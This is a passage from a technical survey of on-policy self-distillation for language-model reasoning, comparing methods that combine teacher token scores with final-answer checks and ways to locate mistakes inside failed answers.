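A model that can see the solution has little reason to express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 problems that were difficult for it. They counted how often it used ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

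| Hidden text | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers contain fewer such words, but the rate of these words also fell, from 14 to about 5 per 1,000 tokens. Training a student toward such a teacher also makes them rarer in the student's answers.

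Kim and colleagues first tested the effect through imitation. They trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written without help and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in view. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% for the first copy and to 20.2% for the second. Every training answer was correct, so wrong answers did not cause the decline. When the model was trained with SDPO and the teacher saw full solutions, accuracy on the same test fell by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up, without the reasoning behind it. Training with GRPO slightly improved the model.

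This result mainly concerns the student's ability to recover from mistakes. But a model that expresses less doubt doesn't always reason worse. On chemistry questions, SDPO made answers much shorter while raising an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.2% to 80.9%. In one GRPO answer that Hübotter and colleagues compare, the model wrote "Wait" 25 times and kept returning to the same reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident answers work when test questions closely resemble the training questions, and that doubt matters more on unfamiliar problems.

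Teaching corrections directly may not be an easy fix. Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified corrections that began from the students' own flawed prefixes. The students became better at predicting such corrections, but after 48 updates they recovered from held-out errors less often than students trained with ordinary OPSD. The pilot used only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model, and the models already solved most of them before training.

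### When the solution is wrong

If students learned mainly from the hidden solution's content, a wrong solution should do real harm. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, tested this with 4-billion-parameter students. A larger expert model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only the problems with both a right and a wrong solution. One group of students had teachers that saw only right solutions, and another had teachers that saw only wrong ones. Other students imitated the same solutions directly. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points.

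| Training | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD, correct solutions | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| OPSD, incorrect solutions | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| Imitation, correct solutions | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| Imitation, incorrect solutions | +0.56 | +0.93 |

With OPSD, incorrect solutions helped as much as correct ones on text and nearly as much on images. Radevski and colleagues contrast this with imitation, where incorrect solutions gave worse results than correct ones on images. But on text, imitating correct solutions did much more harm than imitating incorrect ones, so the two sets of solutions must differ in more than correctness.

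The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare the direction in which different hidden solutions would push the student's predictions with the direction in which a correct solution would push them.

| Hidden text compared with a correct solution | Text problems | Problems with images |
|---|---|---|
| Another correct solution | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| The same solution with a wrong final answer | 0.99 | 0.98 |
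| A solution to another problem | 0.63 | 0.34 |

An incorrect solution pushes the student in almost the same direction as a second correct one. But the expert could solve every problem in the experiment, so its wrong solutions were probably close to correct, with many sound steps. The errors also had little chance to have an effect, because 69% of the student's answers reached the 1,024-token limit before stating a result, and the final answer made up at most 2.3% of the tokens. Wrong solutions to problems the expert can't solve might do more damage.

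On text, a solution to another problem still produced about half as much divergence as the right one. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained students with teachers that were shown solutions to other problems throughout training. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solutions and to 55.8% with solutions to other problems. Both student and teacher answered without a separate thinking stage, so a difference in thinking mode can't explain this gain. Showing the teacher worked physics solutions, however, lowered accuracy and led to repetitive answers.

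Qiu and Agarwal found that the teacher's use of thinking mode can matter more than its access to the solution. When the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, students whose teacher saw only the question outscored those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. So a student can improve a lot under self-distillation without learning anything from the hidden solutions.

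Showing the teacher the solution can still help if training discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution. A variant called Purified OPSD does this. When student and teacher both used thinking mode, it left students 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy after 100 steps, while ordinary OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it.

### A wrong solution is not a flawed prefix

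The experiment by Radevski and colleagues changed the hidden text in the teacher's prompt, not the text the student had written, so it doesn't show that the student's own mistakes do little harm in self-distillation. The hidden text affects only the teacher's side of the comparison between the two models, and the student never trains on its words. If the hidden solution has nine sound steps and one bad one, the teacher can still favor sound choices at most points in the student's answer.

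By contrast, both models continue from a mistake in the student's prefix, so they may agree on what follows it. Every student trained with OPSD in the experiment learned from its own answers, presumably with similar shares of mistakes, so the results don't show how the teacher scores text after a mistake.

The two problems can combine when the hidden text contains the same mistake as the student's answer. If the teacher's prompt includes "20% of 40 is 8" and the student writes the same thing, the mistake makes the hidden text more probable and so gets a positive score. An expert's errors may often differ from a small student's, but the mistakes are certain to match if the prompt includes the student's own failed attempt. Hübotter and colleagues added that attempt to the teacher's prompt, alongside feedback and a successful solution. When the teacher wrote new programs, the share that produced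 the same output as the failed attempt rose from 10.1% to 30.0%. The trained student's accuracy was 44.5%, compared with 48.3% when the prompt left the attempt out.

A fuller test would use student answers with known mistakes and give the teacher a correct solution, a solution with a different mistake, or one with the same mistake. It would compare the scores at the mistake and at each later token. If the student's mistake received a positive score only when the teacher's solution contained the same mistake, developers could often use unverified solutions from a different model, but they would need to keep the student's own errors out of the teacher's prompt.

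## Combining a check of the final answer with token-level scores

Developers can put a known solution in the teacher's prompt and also compare the student's final answer with it. In the shirt problem, the teacher that missed the mistake gave the three phrases of the wrong answer scores of −0.04, +0.04 and +0.12. Comparing the final answer, "48", with the correct price of $50 shows that it is wrong. If two of the student's eight answers are right, GRPO gives every phrase of this wrong answer a score of −0.58.

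The simplest combination adds the two signals, with a weight $\lambda$ on the GRPO value $A$:

$$\hat{A}_t = s_t + \lambda A.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the three phrases get −0.62, −0.54 and −0.46, so training discourages all of them. In practice, adding the two signals together has made little difference. In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 64.75% accuracy over eight math benchmarks with both signals and 64.71% with OPD alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 50.97% with both and 50.88% with OPD alone. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the sum slightly worse than OPD alone with two other pairs of models.

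One likely reason is that GRPO contributes nothing when a student's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. In a run by Shi and colleagues with four answers per question, this happened for about 65% of questions. The weight is also hard to choose and depends on the objective. In the fork example, the reward needed a weight above 5.3 nats only because the objective counted later disagreement. Most newer methods therefore use the check to control how training applies the teacher's scores.

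### Training only where the check and the teacher agree

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, RG-OPD, keeps or discards whole answers. It adds up the scores in an answer, $S = \sum_t s_t$, and trains on the answer only if

$$(A > 0 \text{ and } S > 0) \quad \text{or} \quad (A \le 0 \text{ and } S < 0).$$

The method therefore keeps an above-average answer if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a below-average answer if the teacher assigns it a lower one. It applies ordinary reverse KL to the answers it keeps.

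The shirt answer with the undetected mistake has $S = +0.12$, so RG-OPD discards it. If the teacher flags the mistake, $S$ is −2.14, and RG-OPD trains on the whole answer, including the positive scores after the mistake. $S$ is negative on average, so many small differences in wording can keep a long wrong answer in training even when the teacher missed the mistake.

If all the answers to a question are right, they all have $A = 0$, so the condition $A \le 0$ makes the gate treat them like failures. The gate then keeps the right answers to which the teacher assigns lower probability, and training makes the student less likely to produce them. This is one of the two problems the method is meant to prevent.

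Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, RG-OPD averaged 46.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for plain OPD. With about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.7% and 50.9%. They did not compare RG-OPD with GRPO. The gate kept about 90% of the tokens at first and about 70% later, so most of the training remained ordinary OPD.

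### Letting the check decide the direction

Lin and colleagues' method, OPDVR, applies the check at every token. It removes negative scores from right answers and positive scores from wrong ones:

$$s'_t = \begin{cases}\max(0, s_t) & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \min(0, s_t) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The scores in the shirt answer become −0.04, 0 and 0. Training no longer rewards the fluent continuation, but it still barely penalizes the mistake. The rule can also remove useful feedback. The correcting teacher described earlier gave "wait" a score of +3.48 after the mistake. If the student writes "wait" but still reaches a wrong answer, OPDVR replaces that reward with zero.

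OPDVR averaged 49.1% over six math benchmarks, compared with 47.8% for plain OPD, when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from a version of itself with extra reinforcement learning. With a smaller student and a larger teacher, OPDVR averaged 22.8% and OPD 20.9%. In a separate test, a variant that takes the sign from the GRPO value instead of the right-or-wrong result reached 49.4%, compared with 48.4% for OPD and 44.8% for GRPO.

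OPDVR sets between 40% and 50% of the scores to zero. To find out whether those scores were harmful, Lin and colleagues trained a student only on them. The student reached 44.6%, worse than plain OPD but better than the 42.0% it started with. The removed scores therefore contained some useful guidance.

*Self-Distilled RLVR*, whose teacher is the student model shown the correct final answer, gives the teacher less influence. The GRPO value decides whether a token's probability rises or falls, and the teacher only adjusts the size of the change:

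$$\hat{A}_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(A)\,s_t},\,0.8,\,1.2\big)\Big].$$

The clip function keeps the adjustment between 0.8 and 1.2. In a wrong answer, tokens with negative scores get a larger penalty and tokens with positive scores a smaller one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the phrases in the shirt answer get −0.59, −0.57 and −0.54, so the penalty on the mistake is only slightly larger than the others.

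Yang, Qin and colleagues report that this rule averaged 56.2% over five benchmarks with images, compared with 53.9% for GRPO alone and 52.9% for a weighted sum of GRPO and OPSD. The gain is surprisingly large given the teacher's limited influence. They start $\lambda$ at 0.5 and lower it to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, so the teacher never changes a token's update by more than 10% and has no influence after step 50. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the same rule scored 44.8% with the 4-billion-parameter student, three points below plain OPD, but slightly outperformed plain OPD with the smaller student.

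### Extra guidance on failed answers

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, tested whether disagreement with the teacher can identify wrong answers. For math it scored 0.50 and 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5, and for code it scored 0.60. They therefore let the check decide which answers need the teacher. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the share of the group's answers that are right. DiffGate uses

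$$\hat{A}_t = A + \lambda(1-p)^{\gamma}(1-R)\cdot 2\tanh(s_t/2).$$

The method uses ordinary GRPO for right answers and adds the teacher's score for wrong ones. A hyperbolic tangent keeps this score between −2 and +2, and it has more weight on questions the student rarely solves. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and two right answers out of eight, the phrases in the shirt answer get combined scores of −0.59, −0.56 and −0.53.

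If all eight answers are wrong, $A$ is zero and the phrases get −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. DiffGate is therefore a milder form of plain OPD on the hardest questions and again rewards the text that follows an undetected mistake.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for two Qwen3 students with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

| Student and task | Plain OPD | GRPO | DiffGate |
|---|---|---|---|
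| 0.6B, math | 12.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| 1.7B, math | 19.3 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| 0.6B, code | 29.9 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| 1.7B, code | 43.2 | 43.4 | 45.2 |

DiffGate improves on plain OPD everywhere, but on GRPO only for code. The teacher adds most to GRPO on questions where every attempt fails. These soon became rare in math, but for the smaller student they still made up about 20% of the coding questions near the end of training. However, DiffGate raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.1 to 5.7 points over GRPO in both subjects.

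### Testing the teacher on the question first

*Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) applies the check to the teacher's own answers. In its method, TGOPD, the teacher answers each question three times while the student is writing. If at least two answers are right, the student trains with plain OPD. Otherwise it trains with a form of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation:

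$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if the teacher passes,}\\ R - \bar{R} & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

Three attempts give only a rough estimate. A teacher that solves a question 30% of the time still has a 22% chance of passing. But a teacher's confidence may be an even worse guide. On coding questions that the teacher usually failed, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time.

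The test also doesn't measure whether a teacher can detect a student's mistake. A teacher that always solves the shirt problem passes, even if its scores don't reflect the mistake in the student's answer. The teacher-completion experiments showed that solving a question from the start is easier than recovering from a student's flawed prefix.

The AllSpark team compared several methods on math, coding and instruction following. Students and teachers started from the same models, and the teachers were then trained with GRPO, so the teachers' scores also show what outcome-only training can achieve. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, in percent.

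| Training | 4B student | 35B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| GRPO only (the teachers) | 57.6 | 64.9 |
| Plain OPD | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| RG-OPD | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Rule based on *Self-Distilled RLVR* | 44.6 | 59.2 |
| TrOPD | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| TGOPD | 56.7 | 63.5 |

TGOPD scored 2.1 and 1.1 points higher than plain OPD but 0.9 and 1.4 points lower than outcome-only training, although the team did not match the compute. TrOPD, which limits the teacher's influence where the two models disagree strongly and uses no outcome check, came within 0.2 points of TGOPD at the smaller size. The rule from *Self-Distilled RLVR* left the smaller student worse than before training, but the AllSpark team used it with a separate teacher that did not see the answer.

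On math, skipping the questions the teacher failed gave the smaller student about half of TGOPD's gain over plain OPD, and training on those questions with GRPO gave the rest. When one small student trained on all three subjects at once, skipping those questions worked better than using GRPO on them.

Shi and colleagues' method, VOPD, instead tests whether the teacher ranks the student's answers correctly. For each question, it calculates the correlation $c$ between the answers' rewards and how strongly the teacher prefers each answer, relative to the student before training. The loss is

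$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T) - \lambda c \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_0(v)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the untrained student. With the recommended $\lambda = 0.25$, the first update is between 0.75 and 1.25 times as large as in plain OPD. A higher correlation moves the student further toward, and later beyond, the teacher.

VOPD averaged 66.4% with the 4-billion-parameter student and 53.3% with the smaller one, gains of 1.7 and 2.4 points over plain OPD. A constant extra pull toward the teacher, with no outcome check, already gave gains of 0.5 and 1.5 points. Shi and colleagues also use a constant pull when a question's answers are all right or all wrong. If all the answers contain the same undetected mistake, VOPD therefore follows the teacher more closely than plain OPD does.

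### OG-OPSD, a worked example

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the check to choose both the loss and the part of an answer that the student trains on. Its method, OG-OPSD, works as follows:

1. The student answers a question, and the software checks the final answer.
2. The teacher, with a reference solution in its prompt, computes its predictions for the student's text.
3. If the answer is right, the student trains with forward KL on every token.
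4. If it is wrong, the student trains with reverse KL, but only on the opening of the answer.

The choice of KL direction follows from how each loss weights a token. Let $r(v) = \pi_T(v)/\pi_S(v)$. At a fixed prefix, the two updates are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\big(r(v)-1\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_S(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log r(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_S(v).$$

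The weights $r-1$ and $\log r$ always have the same sign, so both losses push a token in the same direction. But $r-1$ cannot fall below −1 and grows quickly for tokens the teacher prefers, while $\log r$ can become very negative and grows slowly. The table uses the earlier example of a teacher with the solution in its prompt.

| Phrase after the mistake | Student | Teacher | Forward weight | Reverse weight |
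|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so it cost 48" | 0.90 | 0.15 | −0.83 | −1.79 |
| "wait" | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.38 | −0.47 |
| "so it cost 50" | 0.02 | 0.80 | +39.00 | +3.69 |

In a wrong answer, reverse KL more than doubles the penalty on the false conclusion and cuts the reward for the unjustified jump to 50 to about a tenth. In a right answer, forward KL limits the damage if the teacher disfavors a valid method. Forward KL also gives large rewards to jumps based on the hidden solution, although the software caps each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss.

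The cut-off for wrong answers comes from the teacher's entropy, which the researchers measure before training. If $\bar{H}^{\text{right}}_n$ and $\bar{H}^{\text{wrong}}_n$ are its averages over the first $n$ tokens of right and wrong answers, the cut-off $N$ is the last position at which the two curves cross:

$$N = \max\{n : \Delta_{n-1}\Delta_n \le 0\}, \qquad \Delta_n = \bar{H}^{\text{wrong}}_n - \bar{H}^{\text{right}}_n.$$

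For the 4-billion-parameter model, this is the 100-token limit mentioned earlier, and the method applies it to every wrong answer. The loss for an answer of length $L$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_S)_t + (1-R)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)_t\big],$$

where $T$ is $L$ for a right answer and the smaller of $L$ and $N$ for a wrong one.

Because the loss is divided by $T$, each of the first 100 tokens in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens counts for 1/100 of the loss, compared with 1/10,000 if the student trained on the whole answer. The cut-off makes the updates to the opening a hundred times stronger. Any mistake after token 100 gets no penalty, and in a long answer the first 100 tokens may mostly restate the problem.

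The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 12 attempts at each problem.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | OPSD | OG-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| 1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
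| 4B, HMMT 2025 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| 8B, HMMT 2025 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 45.8 | 48.9 |

OG-OPSD scored highest in all nine comparisons. Its gains over OPSD averaged 2.1 to 2.7 points. Its gains over GRPO averaged 6.7 points for the smallest model and 2.2 and 2.4 points for the two larger ones. The tests have only ninety problems in total, so gains of two points are uncertain, but their consistency is encouraging.

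The check accounts for only part of the improvement, since PW-OPSD, which weights tokens by position and uses no outcome check, already scored 0.5 to 1.7 points above OPSD. Still, the researchers found that accuracy fell when they swapped the two KL directions, when they shortened right answers as well as wrong ones, and when they trained on wrong answers in full. These results support both parts of the rule.

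Shortening wrong answers this much comes close to training only on right ones, which lowered accuracy by about a point in Ma's experiment. OG-OPSD may do better because it keeps the opening, or because of its choice of loss. The researchers did not measure whether specific mistakes became rarer. Training on math with OG-OPSD lowered coding accuracy by 1.0 to 8.2 points, compared with 8.0 to 13.9 for ordinary OPSD.

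### What each rule does in four cases

The table shows how each rule changes a token's probability. "Teacher agrees" means the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and "disagrees" means a lower one. For RG-OPD, the comparison covers the whole answer.

| Rule | Right answer, teacher agrees | Right answer, teacher disagrees | Wrong answer, teacher agrees | Wrong answer, teacher disagrees |
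|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain OPD | raises | lowers | raises | lowers |
| RG-OPD | trains with plain OPD | skips | skips | trains with plain OPD |
| OPDVR | raises | no change | no change | lowers |
| *Self-Distilled RLVR* | raises more | raises less | lowers less | lowers more |
| DiffGate | raises, ignoring the teacher | raises, ignoring the teacher | usually lowers less; raises if all answers failed | lowers more |
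| TGOPD, teacher passes | raises | lowers | raises | lowers |
| TGOPD, teacher fails | raises | raises | lowers | lowers |
| OG-OPSD | raises strongly | lowers within a limit | raises mildly in the opening only | lowers strongly in the opening only |
| VOPD, first update | raises | lowers | raises | lowers |

The entries for *Self-Distilled RLVR* and for TGOPD with a failing teacher assume that the group contains both right and wrong answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, neither rule changes anything. DiffGate also changes nothing when every answer is right.

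The most important signal to remove is the reward for text that continues an undetected mistake. OPDVR removes it from every wrong answer, and OG-OPSD removes it after the cut-off. RG-OPD removes it only if the scores for the whole answer add up to more than zero, and TGOPD only if the teacher fails the question. DiffGate and *Self-Distilled RLVR* outweigh the reward with a penalty for the wrong answer, but that penalty applies only if another answer in the group is right.

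Removing a reward doesn't teach the student the correct step, because a failed check doesn't show what the student should have written. Any correct target has to come from the teacher. RG-OPD, VOPD and OG-OPSD compare many possible tokens, so they can directly raise the probability of a better one. This helps only if the teacher gives the right step a higher probability than the wrong one at the fork. OG-OPSD's teacher is the most likely to do so because its prompt contains a solution, but the fork must be within the first 100 tokens.

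GRPO penalizes sound early steps along with the mistake. DiffGate and *Self-Distilled RLVR* therefore do the same, as does TGOPD when the teacher fails. The teacher's adjustment in *Self-Distilled RLVR* is too small to change this much. OPDVR and OG-OPSD spare sound steps that the teacher agrees with, but they still penalize harmless differences in wording. All of these rules are open to Ma's objection that a token's score and the final result, even together, cannot locate the mistake. OG-OPSD also uses the token's position, but its fixed cut-off does not depend on where an answer went wrong.

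### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A student can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, since two errors may cancel out or the student may guess. Every rule that depends on the final-answer check then treats the faulty reasoning as a success. OPDVR can even do worse than plain OPD in this case. If the teacher gives a faulty step a score of −2.30 but the final answer is right, OPDVR replaces that penalty with zero, while plain OPD keeps it.

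Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *ProcessBench* (2024) gives a baseline from human-checked solutions to competition problems. *FAPO* (2025) examined models before reinforcement learning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven models on difficult math, physics and chemistry questions. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audited a model after reinforcement learning on logic problems, where only the final answer was rewarded.

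| Source | Flaw counted | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench*, OlympiadBench problems | any wrong step | 32.2% |
| *ProcessBench*, Omni-MATH problems | any wrong step | 51.8% |
| *FAPO* | flawed reasoning | 20–40% |
| Ren and colleagues | a shortcut in place of the required reasoning | 8.2–44.1% |
| *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* | the answer does not follow from established steps | 10.6% |

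Older models did much worse on olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an audit in which only 12.5% of OpenAI o1's correct final answers came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek R1's did. The same paper finds that the gap between answers and reasoning shrinks in the largest and best models.

Of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and GPT-4.1 the highest. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because their automatic judge missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had identified. But the judge also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts had accepted. If both error rates applied everywhere, the judge would overstate any true rate below about 30%, so the low figures may be too high.

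A shortcut isn't always a mistake, either. In one of their examples, the model has to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and does so by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. This bypasses the intended number theory, but the primes are correct and no other set would work, so a student that learned this method would not be learning to continue an error.

Many actual errors are also harmless to the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 correct answers whose reasoning contained an error. In eight, the error was in exploratory text or the model later repaired it. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation error that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two answers lacked a valid supporting argument. Counting every answer with a wrong step can therefore greatly overstate how often the reasoning fails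 to support the answer.

Outcome-only training does not necessarily make reasoning worse. In the logic experiment, 94.6% of the steps in 1,768 correct answers were logically valid, even though training never rewarded individual steps. A model trained directly on correct proofs reached 98.2%. *FAPO* also found that flawed reasoning became less common among right answers as training continued. Rewarding right answers reached by flawed reasoning may even help at first, because a student that can't yet solve a problem properly still gets a reward to learn from, but later the same reward can preserve the flawed reasoning.

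Some of these habits resemble the shortcuts that self-distillation can teach. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identified six kinds of faulty reasoning that still lead to the correct answer in a model trained on final answers. In one kind, a "miracle step", the model reaches the right result without any logical connection to the text before it. For example, it might jump from "20% of 40 is 8" to "so it cost 50". OG-OPSD would treat such an answer as correct and apply forward KL throughout, which gives this kind of jump its largest reward.

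### Faulty checks and tasks without one

The check itself can be wrong. For numerical answers, Ren and colleagues accepted anything within 5% of the reference. By that standard, $48 would count as a correct answer to the shirt problem.

The harm from a lax check depends on how often the student is right. Suppose a set of unit tests accepts every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. If the student writes correct programs 30% of the time, then out of 100 programs the tests accept 30 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so 19% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the student succeeds only 5% of the time, about two-thirds of the accepted programs are wrong. A lax check therefore does the most harm on difficult problems, where the student most needs help.

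A faulty test doesn't affect plain OPD, which doesn't use the test result. With OPDVR, a faulty test can remove the teacher's justified penalties from a wrong program. TGOPD uses the same test to evaluate the teacher, so a test that misses a common error may pass both the student's program and a teacher that makes the same error.

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no final answer to check. A program can still verify some requirements. The AllSpark team, for example, used rule-based checks for instruction following, but such rules cannot verify whether an argument is sound. Developers could ask another model to judge the result, but its errors would affect training just as errors in a test do. Even the panel of strong models that Ren and colleagues used agreed with experts only 75.4% of the time about whether a solution relied on a shortcut.

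## Locating the mistake inside a failed answer

Checking the final answer shows that something went wrong but not where. As Ma argued, adding the teacher's disagreement still doesn't locate the mistake. Finding it requires other evidence, such as a judgment of each step, fresh attempts from different points in the answer, or other answers to the same question.

Correcting the scores would be simple if the mistake's location were known. In the shirt problem, a developer who knew that "20% of 40" was the mistake could give that phrase a score of −1 instead of −0.04, set the later scores of +0.04 and +0.12 to zero, and leave the scores of any sound text before it unchanged. The hard part is locating mistakes reliably with a method that is practical for thousands of answers.

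### Judging each step

A process reward model (PRM) judges the individual steps of an answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the text before it, and counts every prefix that contains a wrong step as wrong. The PRM therefore has to find the first error. That error can be a slip that the student later fixes, which a drop in prefix value would not reveal.

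PRMs usually learn from step labels, which are expensive to get from human experts, so researchers have tried several substitutes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates labeled steps from planning problems, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates them from symbolic problems. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM from final answers alone, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distills a language model's own judgments into a PRM.

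The standard test is ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a math solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A process reward model that locates the error in 60% of flawed solutions and reports no error in 90% of sound ones scores 0.72, and one that never reports an error scores zero.

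The substitutes still do worse than real step labels on this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that the best PRM in its comparison was trained on a large set of step labels, while a PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels had a very low F1. Training on 20,000 symbolic examples raised another model's F1 on math from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100.

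General-purpose models can also judge steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* tested several on 100 generated solutions of seven to ten steps.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |

Finding the first error is harder because a single false alarm before it makes the result wrong. If the error is in step 4, a model has to judge four steps in a row correctly. If judgments were independent, GPT-5 would do this 56% of the time and Gemini 3.1 78% of the time, close to the measured figures. Reasoning models often write answers far longer than ten steps, and for an error in step 50, the same calculation gives Gemini 3.1 a 5% chance. These estimates are rough because real judgments are not independent.

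If feedback places the mistake at the wrong step, the training update penalizes a sound step and leaves the mistake unpenalized. PRMs are also concentrated in mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, lists only two open PRMs trained exclusively on reasoning outside mathematics.

### Continuing from successive cuts

Another approach needs no step labels. The student restarts from several points in its failed answer and writes several new endings from each, and a program checks their final answers. The share of correct endings from each point estimates the value of the prefix up to there, and the mistake should lie where that share drops.

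Suppose a failed answer has 1,800 tokens. These invented results come from eight endings at each of five cuts.

| Cut after token | Right endings | Estimated prefix value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 600 | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 900 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1,200 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | not meaningful |

The dip at token 600 is well within the noise. The fall of 0.63 between tokens 900 and 1,200, with a standard error of 0.19, is less decisive than it looks because it is the largest of four changes. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large between two given cuts has a 4% probability of occurring by chance, so the probability of seeing one among four pairs could be as high as 16%.

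Pooling the cuts gives stronger evidence. For cuts up to token 900, 17 of 24 endings were right, compared with only 1 of 16 for later cuts, so the prefix value almost certainly fell somewhere near that token. It may not have fallen to zero, because a true value of 0.31 at the last cut would still produce eight failures in a row 5% of the time.

If each completed answer is 1,800 tokens long, like the original, the forty endings take 36,000 tokens, twenty times the length of the original answer. This narrows the mistake's location only to a 300-token stretch. Halving that stretch twice, with eight more endings each time, would narrow it to 75 tokens and take about 12,000 more tokens.

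Actual token use is of the same order. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested nine cuts in each of about 2,100 failed answers, with 32 endings per cut. This took 1.94 billion tokens, or roughly 900,000 per answer. A coarser grid with eight endings per cut used 0.11 billion, or about 51,000 per answer.

Real answers can show the sharp drop that this method relies on. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed answers by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to AIME 2026 problems and sampled 16 endings at each of ten cuts. In the examples they show, the success rate is high at early cuts, falls sharply, and then stays low. But later cuts left the model fewer tokens to finish, so the length limit, rather than a mistake, may explain part of such a drop.

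A trained predictor can replace most of the sampling. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) looks for the first error in how a reward model's score changes from step to step, which takes only one pass over the answer. Jeon and colleagues trained a 130,000-parameter network, on top of a small frozen language model, to choose the best place to cut a failed answer. They trained it without step labels. The network proposed eight cuts in a failed answer, the reasoning model wrote new endings from each, and cuts with more correct endings than average earned a positive reward.

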